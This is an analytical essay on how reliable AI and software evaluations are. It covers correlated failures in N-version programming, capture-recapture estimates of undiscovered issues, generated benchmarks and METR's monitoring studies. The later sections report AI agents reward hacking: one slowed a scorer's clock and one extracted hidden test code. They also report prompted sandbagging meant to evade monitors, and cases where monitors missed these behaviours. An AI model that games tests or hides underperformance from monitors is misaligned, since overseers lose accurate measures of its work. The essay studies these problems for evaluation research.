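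Using programmers at different universities did not help much either. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on tests that the first program also failed.

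However, the same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. Conversely, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs caused failures on the same inputs. So finding out whether two groups would miss the same coupling channels requires comparing what they find, not just how they reason.

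### The objections and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the students had followed no rigorous development process and that 200 test cases were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of the method, and that the 200 cases only checked programs for entry to the experiment after the students had tested them. The students' programs also failed much less often than those in the only earlier UCLA experiment with a published average failure rate, which was 0.27. Knight and Leveson concede that this comparison may be unfair because the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately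 difficult.

Another objection was that the task was too small to allow different designs. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a newer UCLA experiment, though both tasks were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would make the programs more alike. Their reasoning seems right to me, because a specification that states only what a program must do leaves more choices to the programmer.

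The critics also pointed out that identical faults were rare in the newer experiment. But as the cosine example shows, a count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and the UCLA papers did not report a test of independence. Kelly, one of the critics, took part in a separate experiment led by NASA that did test it, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. Its researchers also rejected independence.

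That replication is the best evidence against the claim that careless methods caused the result. The objection to using students is harder to answer, because all of these experiments relied on them. Knight and Leveson could offer only an anecdote in response, in which a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. They also limit their conclusion to the one application they tested.

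Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that three-version systems with majority voting were still, on average, about ten times more reliable than single versions. In the figures from Knight and Leveson's reply, the failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. Some three-version systems were also less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular three-version system.

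### Why working apart is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show why the programmers could have produced this pattern even if they had worked in complete isolation.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let t(x) be the share that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. If we draw two of these programs separately, their failures on a fixed input x are independent, so both fail with probability t(x)².

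The users' inputs vary, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of t² over all inputs, written E[t²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that gives

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

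If t is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, a single program fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.01² = 0.0001 of inputs. In fact both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as many. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of t.

The programmers in this example never influence each other. But when the first program fails, the input must belong to the difficult tenth, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

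This matters more as the target becomes stricter. Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible spread of difficulties in which a single version fails with probability 0.0002, and calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring that below one in a billion. The answer is five if the versions fail independently, but 17 under their model. Experiments cannot easily show that five would be enough, because joint failures at that level are too rare to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is that high.

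Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.65, and a vote of nine with probability 0.73. The probability rises with each additional pair of programs.

### Teams with deliberately different methods

So far both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

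P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, which a variance can never be, both methods fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose methods A and B each have t = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and t = 0 on the rest. If it is the same tenth, the joint failure rate is 0.001, as before. If the two tenths overlap on only 1% of all inputs, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, the rate expected if failures were independent. If they don't overlap at all, the programs never fail together.

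Nobody can assume the favorable case in advance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental programs, as Littlewood and colleagues report. The correlation was positive for the 27 student programs. It was negative in an experiment where researchers had planted the errors, but that example was contrived, and measuring the correlation took 42 programs.

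A different method also has to be reasonably good. Suppose B's programs fail with probability 0.2 on A's difficult tenth and 0.5 on another tenth. B's weakest area now differs from A's, but a program from A and a program from B still both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 of inputs, twice the rate for two programs from A.

### From failed programs to missed channels

The same mathematics applies to people searching for coupling channels. Let t(x) be the probability that a group misses channel x. A channel stays undiscovered only if both groups miss it, so the expected share left undiscovered by two similar groups is E[t²]. If the groups search in different ways, the covariance formula applies.

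Keeping the groups apart from each other and from the detector's developers stops them from copying, but it doesn't make an obscure channel easier to think of. If everyone who works on repair agents thinks first of scores in prompts, then t is low for those scores and high for a filter that silently discards candidates.

To cover more of the unknown cases, an organizer could assign groups different search methods. One group might read source code for every place where an evaluator's output enters memory, another might change evaluators in running agents and trace what changed as a result, and a third might interview developers. A channel remains hidden only if every group misses it, so a result from Littlewood and Miller applies. When there are more groups than methods and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan uses every method and spreads the groups across them as evenly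 as possible. With five groups and three methods, assigning two groups to A, two to B and one to C works better than assigning three to A and one each to B and C.

Any such search raises a further question: how many channels did everyone miss? The overlap between groups contains some information about that.

### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. Suppose they mark 100 fish, and ten of the 50 fish in the second catch have marks. The 100 marked fish are then probably about a fifth of the population, which gives an estimate of 500.

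For two groups of searchers, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of types each group finds and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

A version by Chapman, which behaves better with small counts, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

In AuditRepairBench, the two groups each found two new types. Both found memory-reward echoing, the first also found candidate-pool priming, and the second also found verdict-entropy leakage. The basic formula gives 2 × 2 / 1 = 4 new types in total, and Chapman's gives 3 × 3 / 2 − 1 = 3.5. The groups found three between them, so at first sight they missed at most one.

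The counts are too small to support that reading. With two finds each, the teams could share zero, one or two, and those overlaps would lead to very different conclusions.

| New types in common | Basic estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no upper limit | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

An overlap of one would also be unsurprising if the total were much larger. Suppose each group picks its two types at random from all the new types that exist. If there are 10 types, the groups share at least one 38% of the time, compared with 19% for 20 types and 8% for 50. The observed overlap makes a total of 50 less plausible than four, but it hardly rules out 20.

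The count also depends on how someone divides channels into types. Memory-reward echoing, the one type that both groups found, is close to the existing delayed-memory category. If a reviewer merged those two categories, the groups would have one new type each and none in common, and the basic formula would give no finite estimate.

Comparing everything the groups found, including the familiar channels, would provide more information than comparing only these three types, but it would still leave a problem that larger counts don't solve.

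### Easy patterns make a search look complete

Capture-recapture assumes that all the animals are equally easy to catch. Channels almost certainly are not equally easy to find.

Suppose there are ten patterns. Each group finds any one of three easy patterns with probability 0.9 and any one of seven hard ones with probability 0.05. On average, a group finds

3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.05 = 3.05 patterns,

and the two groups share

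3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.05² = 2.45.

Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimated total of 3.05² / 2.45, or about 3.8 patterns. The two groups together find about 3.7 of the ten patterns, so they miss more than six, but the estimate implies that they miss almost none.

Eckhardt and Lee's variance causes this error too. If q is a group's chance of finding a pattern, the estimate for two similar groups comes out near

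N × (E[q])² / E[q²] = N / (1 + Var(q)/(E[q])²).

Since q is 1 − t, it has the same variance as t. The more the patterns differ in difficulty, the more misses the groups share and the further the estimate falls below the true value. Larger groups of the same kind of searcher might not help, because they could almost certainly find the three easy patterns and still miss most of the others.

The direction of the error changes when groups use different search methods. The next table compares the example above with two others, which also have ten real patterns. In the two new examples, each group finds five patterns with probability 0.9 and the other five with probability 0.1.

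| What the groups find easily | Found by either | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| The same five | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| A different five each | 9.1 | 0.9 | 27.8 |

The last pair of groups finds nine of the ten patterns, by far the most of any pair. But because the two groups seldom find the same ones, the formula gives an estimate of about 19 still hidden. The pair that agrees most on which patterns are easy finds fewer than four, yet by the formula its search looks nearly complete. Overlap can therefore be large because little is left to find or because the groups think alike, and small for the opposite reasons. Reports of independent searches should describe how each group searched as well as what it found.

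One partial check is to hide known channels of varying difficulty in the agents and see how many each group finds. If both groups miss the same planted channels, an estimate based on their overlap is probably too low. The check can only include channels that somebody has thought of.

### Language models as separate authors

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started to experiment with producing many versions of the same program. A developer could just as easily ask several models to search for coupling channels, or to judge the same answers, and count their responses as separate opinions.

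In a programming test by Sunkaraneni and colleagues (2026), repeated attempts by the same model often failed on the same tasks. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano failed on 33% of 500 tasks. If eight attempts had failed independently, all eight would fail on a given task with probability 0.33⁸, or about 0.00014, which is less than one task in the whole benchmark. All eight actually failed on 21%, or about 105 tasks, so about two-thirds of a single attempt's failures were on tasks that none of the eight solved. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, where t is the probability of failing on a given task, the average of t is 0.33 but the average of t⁸ is 0.21, which is possible only if t is close to 1 on many tasks.

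Those attempts came from one model, so they are like eight programmers drawn from the same pool. Having the model review its own work doesn't add a second pool. The largest Qwen model tested by Chen and colleagues (2025) usually preferred its own wrong answers to correct ones, so as a judge it mostly repeated the mistakes it had made as an author.

Different models are closer to Littlewood and Miller's different methods, and the benefit depends on whether the same things are difficult for them. Awuni and colleagues (2026) measured judges' bias toward their own model family, which is a reason to choose models from separate families. But their study measured preferences between answers, not how often two models make the same error, so it can't show how much a second family adds.

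The judge tested by Ji and colleagues (2026) did worse than chance on questions that the answering model rarely got right. If other judges share that weakness, voting makes a panel less accurate on such questions, and a unanimous verdict might be a sign of shared error. Choosing different kinds of judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues note that when two out of three versions must be right, mixing methods can do worse than using one method throughout, even if the methods are equally reliable on their own.

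Before using two models as separate searchers, researchers can measure how much their misses overlap on channels with known answers. Suppose model A misses 20 of 100 channels and model B misses 30. If their misses were independent, they would share about six, and adding B would recover 14 of the channels A missed. If they share 18, B recovers only two. Two models with B's accuracy could differ this much in how many of A's misses they recover, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing the second searcher.

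## Cases generated by programs and by language models

Another way to get cases that nobody has seen is to generate them. A program can produce thousands overnight, and language models can write test questions on almost any subject. The benchmark may still stay within its authors' design space, because people decide what the program may vary and what instructions the model receives.

### One short-circuit case, redrawn

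*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests an agent on 41 families of electrical engineering tasks, each with one public case. The agent writes its answer to a file, and a program recomputes the physics and scores the answer between 0 and 1. A generator creates the hidden cases only when someone runs it with a private seed, a number that determines all its random draws.

One family asks for the largest current that flows when all three phases of a network short together. The public case has a base power of 100 MVA and a voltage of 10.5 kV, which gives a base current of 5.50 kA. With a standard voltage factor of 1.1, the answer is

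1.1 × 5.50 kA / Z,

where Z is the impedance up to the fault, as a fraction of the base impedance. If Z is 0.50, for example, the current is 12.1 kA. The generator makes a hidden case from this in four steps:

1. It draws new numbers under the seed. Suppose Z becomes 0.40.
2. The family's reference solver computes the new answer, 15.1 kA.
3. The evaluator checks that this answer meets every constraint.
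4. The generator changes the answer slightly to see whether a nearby one scores higher.

If the case fails any check, the generator draws again. The last check matters little here, because the formula has only one answer. It matters more when the agent has to schedule power plants at the lowest cost, because scores in that family are relative to the solver's best schedule. Finding a cheaper schedule nearby would show that the scale is wrong, but the check could miss a much cheaper one far from the solver's answer.

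An agent that has memorised 12.1 kA fails the new case, because its answer must be within about 0.1% of the correct one. The operator can also publish the generator's code and keep only the seed secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with private test content and a public design, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They also point out that testing a commercial model through its API sends the questions to the provider, so a private test can leak each time someone uses it. A generator can replace the leaked cases with almost no effort.

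### What a new seed changes

Trashchenkov drew eight variants of each family, 328 in total, and all of them passed the checks. The continuous quantities typically varied by about a fifth of their average. In 40 families all eight variants were distinct, but the family about locating a fault produced only four distinct ones because it had few possible locations.

Three coding agents then attempted one public and one hidden case per family. Codex averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the hidden ones, Cursor 0.973 and 1.000, and OpenCode 0.951 and 0.973. There was no sign of memorisation, which would have raised the public scores above the hidden ones. The hidden cases are mainly a protection against memorisation later, when models have had time to train on the public cases.

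Nearly all the difference for Codex and Cursor comes from one task, scheduling electric-car batteries during a power cut. All three agents failed the public version, and Trashchenkov calls this failure a genuine capability gap. But Codex and Cursor produced valid schedules for the redrawn version, so the gap seems to depend on the numbers used in the task. A dozen redraws of that family would show how often the agents fail, which a single fixed case can't.

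A new seed doesn't change the 41 families or which quantities each family's generator may vary, so even a million variants would stay within the author's design. A similar generator for AuditRepairBench could redraw the patches and the judge's scores in a case where the selector reads those scores. But it would produce candidate-pool priming, where a filter has already removed some candidates, only if somebody had written a family for it.

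### When the solver and the evaluator share a mistake

The acceptance rule also makes every hidden case depend on the reference solver's definition of a correct answer, which was wrong in Trashchenkov's fault-location family.

In a simplified version of that task, a power line runs from A through B and C to D, with an indicator at each point. An indicator registers a fault current only if the fault is further down the line. If the indicators at A and B register a current and the one at C does not, the fault is between B and C. But the evaluator's code used a rule in which the indicator at the far end of the faulty section registers too. With that rule, the same readings would mean the fault is between A and B.

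The reference solver used the same function as the evaluator, so the two agreed and the case passed every check. The error became apparent only because all three agents gave the same answer to a hidden case and that answer fitted the indicator readings. Redrawing helped, since the public case had not exposed the bug, but revealing it also required the agents' knowledge of physics.

Trashchenkov now treats a unanimous failure as a reason to inspect the task. This works while agents are good enough that they rarely all fail a valid task, and it can miss errors that the agents share with the evaluator. Hand calculations are a more independent check, but so far they cover only three families.

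### Language models as question writers

Language models can vary more than the numbers in a case. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used them to write new questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe). The models worked from "domain cards", structured summaries of the topics, terms and sample questions in existing benchmarks. They wrote 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed the quality checks.

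A panel of models, including all those that wrote the questions, then answered them. The average scores form a designer-answerer matrix, with a row for each model that answered and a column for each model that wrote questions. A model's self gap is its score on its own questions minus its score on other models' questions. The family gap is the same calculation for questions written by any model from the same developer.

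These gaps are easy to misread. Suppose models A and B answer each other's questions and their own.

| Answering model | Questions by A | Questions by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A has a self gap of −0.10 and B has one of +0.13. A's questions are harder for both models, which makes A look bad at its own questions and makes B appear to favor its own. A scores 0.02 higher than B on A's questions and 0.01 lower on B's. Together, the two models gain only 0.03 from answering their own questions, an average of 0.015 each.

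Zheng and colleagues warn about this problem, and some of their other figures allow a rough correction for it. The table covers the English computer science questions, the only set with eight model families. The panel gap is how much better or worse all the answering models did on a family's questions than on the rest, calculated from the average difficulty of each model's questions. All figures are in percentage points.

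| Family | Family gap | Panel gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Qwen's negative gap disappears after the correction because its questions were the hardest for all the models. Seven of the eight families end up within about a point of zero. Claude's remaining gap of −6.1 points is based on 243 questions and is a little over two standard errors from zero. With eight families, one result like that could be luck. The correction is approximate because the panel gap leaves out questions that needed a judge.

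Family effects in question writing therefore look small, at least here. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded about 22% of the answers, and Gemini models also wrote and answered questions. Any preference for its own family in grading would affect the matrix, and comparing difficulty wouldn't remove that effect.

### Choosing a model to write the test

Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them. The writing score measured how well a model's questions separated strong models from weak ones, with penalties for broken questions and for questions that weak models got right more often than strong ones.

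They conclude that writing good questions is a distinct ability. That may be right, but at most eight models filled both roles, and with eight, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.45 to 0.85. The link could be strong or absent. It is safer to judge a model by the questions it writes. GPT-5 mini had 3.5% of its questions rejected, and Qwen3-Next had 14.1%.

This kind of quality score doesn't reward a question for being new, though. A question that every model on the panel fails earns no credit because it doesn't separate the models, even if it tests something all the other questions miss. The filter may also remove such questions, because its quality judge sees sample answers from the panel, and the answer key can look wrong when most models make the same mistake. The checks removed 19% of the adversarial questions, which were written to trip models up, and 8% of the ordinary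 ones. Many of the rejected questions were probably broken, since tricky questions are harder to write well. Human experts could review a sample of them to estimate how many were sound.

The domain cards limit novelty more directly, because each question had to belong to a topic on the card. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the cards have the same gaps as the original benchmarks. Using models instead of human authors in this setup makes a test cheaper to refresh, but the people who wrote the original benchmarks still decide what it covers. A model given a card of the known coupling channels would likewise write more examples of those channels. To find others, it would need something to search, such as the source code of real agents, and a way to confirm its findings without relying on the existing detector.

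### A developer who trains for the test

A test's coverage also affects what developers build. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a tester who moves first and a developer who responds. Each task f has a weight μ(f), which is how much it matters to society, and the tester wants a model θ with a high value of

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ),

where f(θ) is the model's score on the task. The tester knows only some of the tasks. The developer knows a different set, which may include tasks the tester has never thought of, and wants only a high published score.

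Suppose coding, mathematics and safety matter equally, but the tester knows only the first two. The developer has one unit of effort to divide, and the developer's score on each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the tester announces the two tasks, the developer puts half the effort into each and scores 0.71 on each and 0 on safety. The average across all three is 0.47.

Suppose the tester keeps the tasks secret and draws one at random. If the developer thinks all three are equally likely, it divides its effort evenly and scores 0.58 on each, so the social average rises to 0.58. The tester still can't test safety, so the improvement comes entirely from the developer's mistaken belief that the tester might.

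Truong and colleagues prove that the social loss under this random draw is at most 4B times the distance between the weights the developer expects and the true weights. B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the developer has never heard of safety testing, secrecy gives it no reason to work on safety.

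In this model, the private seed in the power systems benchmark would do little to broaden a developer's effort. It hides the numbers, but the developer can read the list of all 41 families and train for those.

### Leakage, variance and outside feedback

Secrecy becomes less effective with repeated testing. Suppose the developer in the example has now seen six tests, three on coding and three on mathematics. If it started by giving each of the three tasks a weight of one, it now puts the chance of a safety test at 1/9. It cuts its effort on safety to about 3%, and the social average falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

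A tester can slow this down by using fewer tasks in each round, but the published score then becomes noisier. With k tasks drawn from a large stock, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the weight of that evidence in its beliefs is

kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist. If N is 400, this reaches one half after 100 rounds with four tasks each, or after 13 rounds with 32 tasks each. In exchange, using 32 tasks makes the score's standard error almost three times smaller.

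Those times depend heavily on how firmly the developer holds its initial beliefs. The proof by Truong and colleagues gives these beliefs the same weight as N observed tasks. The theorem as printed implies that they have the total weight of only one task, in which case the evidence would count for half after a single task.

Without new kinds of task, the developer eventually learns what the tester leaves out. The proposed remedy is for the tester to find gaps in its coverage and move a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near each gap. In the model, the original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, so with ρ = 0.1 about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. The proof does not rule out some lasting misalignment unless every correction matches society's full mix of needs.

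Information about gaps has to come from outside the tester's list. Truong and colleagues suggest using user complaints, assuming that users encounter all tasks equally often and complain more about worse failures. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad answers in Welsh. It fits coupling channels poorly, because leaderboard readers can't see that an agent's selector had access to the judge's scores, so they have nothing to complain about. Finding those channels requires records of what happened inside real runs.

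Corrections can also be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### What the MMLU-Pro experiment tests

To try the model on realistic tasks, Truong and colleagues took the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They used a statistical model to reduce the questions to eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated tester knew 90 of the tasks, all of which used only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

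A developer that knew about all eight skills and sampled enough tasks came close to the social optimum under a random test. It never did when the tester published the tasks, no matter how many. Without correction, misalignment kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when each round used more tasks. With correction, misalignment rose and then fell. Results were worst when testers revealed many tasks and rarely updated them.

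Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. In two simulations it gave about 10 and 12, but the best values were 3 and 34. They still consider it serviceable, partly because a wide range of values worked almost equally well in the second simulation.

The experiment is semi-synthetic, since the tasks come from real answers but the developer is a simulation that follows the theory's rules. It can show that the predicted patterns hold with a realistic mix of skills, but it provides no evidence about how AI companies respond to secret tests. The model also has only one developer, while *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models several competing developers. The skills unknown to the tester were ones the experimenters had found in MMLU-Pro and then hidden, so they resemble the held-out categories in AuditRepairBench more than the channels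 its outside groups found.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, uses a simulation to compare benchmark scores with how well models serve users. Making the tests private narrowed the gap between the two on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. The private tests also weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The private version of a clinical benchmark gave more credit for reasoning, where models were strong, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose although users were no better off. When the private tests kept the public weights, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. A generator that redraws only the numbers should avoid this problem as long as the new cases require the same skills in the same proportions.

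## Patterns found in real runs

Logs of real agent runs can contain behavior that nobody wrote a test case for. Someone still has to notice that behavior and label it, and they can make mistakes at either step.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, collected examples of such behavior in MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Each transcript is a full record of an agent's messages, commands and results. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking, which here includes bypassing a task's constraints or ignoring its instructions, and in sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. None of the labels covers evaluator-mediated selection. But like Hu and colleagues, METR needed real cases to test a detector and had few of them.

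### 171 unprompted cases and 1,505 prompted ones

METR's researchers first searched runs they already had for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had language models classify some of the transcripts. People then reviewed every positive case. The search found 171 runs in which a model showed a labelled behavior without prompting.

The search found models giving up early, but none of the more serious kinds of sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made detection too easy, so a second model edited them out, changing, for example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". Every reasoning trace in the collection went through the same editing step so that signs of editing would not identify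 the prompted runs.

| Behavior | Unprompted runs | Prompted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 98 | 0 |
| Giving up early | 32 | 0 |
| Reasoning about the task or the test | 15 | 268 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 445 |
| Refusal | 0 | 419 |
| Solving only part of the problem | 0 | 223 |
| Imitating a weaker model | 0 | 150 |
| Other, such as hardcoded answers | 32 | 0 |

Six unprompted runs appear in two rows. METR counts 103 examples of reward hacking in the 98 runs because five runs have both reward-hacking labels.

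All the reward hacking cases are natural, while nearly all the sandbagging cases were prompted. Prompting models to hack their rewards did not work well, so METR could not use it to add more reward hacking cases. Of the 98 natural cases, 44 came from one OpenAI model, o3, which limits their variety. All the prompted cases came from a single model following METR's own prompts, so METR's choice of prompts limits what they cover.

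### How the monitors did

The detectors were language models, which METR calls monitors. Each read a transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimates that its staff can handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

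The natural and prompted cases also differ in behavior, so these figures don't show that natural cases are easier to detect. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while some sandbagging appears only in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking but hurt their detection of sandbagging. The label for reasoning about the task covers both natural and prompted runs, so comparing their detection rates within that label would be fairer, although 15 natural runs is a small sample.

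METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious and that real sandbagging might leave no trace in a transcript. The 87% for reward hacking may also be too high, because language models helped find some of the cases, so hacks that models tend to overlook were less likely to enter the test set.

Monitors missed some obvious hacks that METR found by other means. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead made the scorer's clock run 1,000 times slower. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not mocked any timers.

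METR's main results use only benign runs as negatives for each behavior. When the negatives also included other labelled behaviors, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because the monitors tended to confuse the target behavior with the others. A monitor that is good at detecting that something is wrong can therefore still be poor at identifying which behavior occurred.

### One model with three time horizons

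Classification can change a headline result as well as a detector's score. METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons from the same runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
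|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

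An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Suppose also that its odds of success (successes divided by failures) equal its time horizon divided by the task length. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives odds of 3/7 and a horizon of 20 × 3/7, or about 8.6 hours. Discarding them gives 20 hours, and counting them as successes gives 20 × 7/3, or about 47 hours.

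If the reviewers count one of the four cheating runs as an honest success, the lowest estimate rises from 8.6 to 13.3 hours. If they catch all four but also mistake an honest success for cheating, it falls to 5 hours. The result therefore depends on how well METR's reviewers recognise cheating, even under its standard method of counting cheating as failure.

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

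METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest seems to me the most useful measure of what the model achieved within the rules, but it counts every task on which the model cheated as one it couldn't have solved honestly. Rerunning those tasks after closing the loopholes would help show which ones it could solve honestly.

One of the exploits also resembles a coupling channel. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. If it used that information to choose its next submission, the evaluator's signal influenced its choice of answer through a channel the model built during the run. A detector that looks for channels only in an agent's original source code would miss this channel.

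The scorer was also a focus of the agents' efforts in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes METR's investigation with Redwood Research.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Sometimes the unplanned behavior is legitimate and the evaluator is wrong to reject it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Before its release, the tasks went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to exploit the tests. Within months of the release, there were more than 50 open defect reports from users.

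Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, used AI agents to combine such reports with the task files and logs of past runs. Maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, including 14 that earlier audits and public reports had missed.

In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions didn't match the test. For example, one test passed only if a database file was unchanged byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instructions. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the release. In 29%, limits on time or computing resources were too tight for correct solutions to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one defect.

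Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and most of the gain came from five tasks. Agents had passed each of those at most 15% of the time because the tests rejected valid solutions that the test writers had not expected. After the repair, agents passed more than half the time.

The ranking changed much less, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. For 19 agents, this corresponds to a typical move of between one and two places, and the largest move was three. The broad order is therefore fairly reliable, but a lead of one or two places is not. A stable ranking also does not rule out coupling channels, because the repairs changed the tasks but not the agents' selectors.

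The default time limit also affected comparisons. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex agent software than with a simpler alternative, Terminus-2. When both had up to 32 times as long, most of that difference disappeared, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

Against the final list of repairs, the audit had a recall of 71% and a precision of 57%. These figures are consistent with the audit flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the list. Buchanan and colleagues say the figures don't measure independent discovery, because the audit helped to produce the list.

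A better test used 34 randomly chosen tasks from a new collection called Harbor-Index, and people reviewed every task, including those the audit had not flagged. The audit flagged 14 tasks, and reviewers confirmed 12 of them. They also found problems the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers. Reviewing only the flagged tasks would not have revealed these problems.

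### An audit of 168 benchmarks

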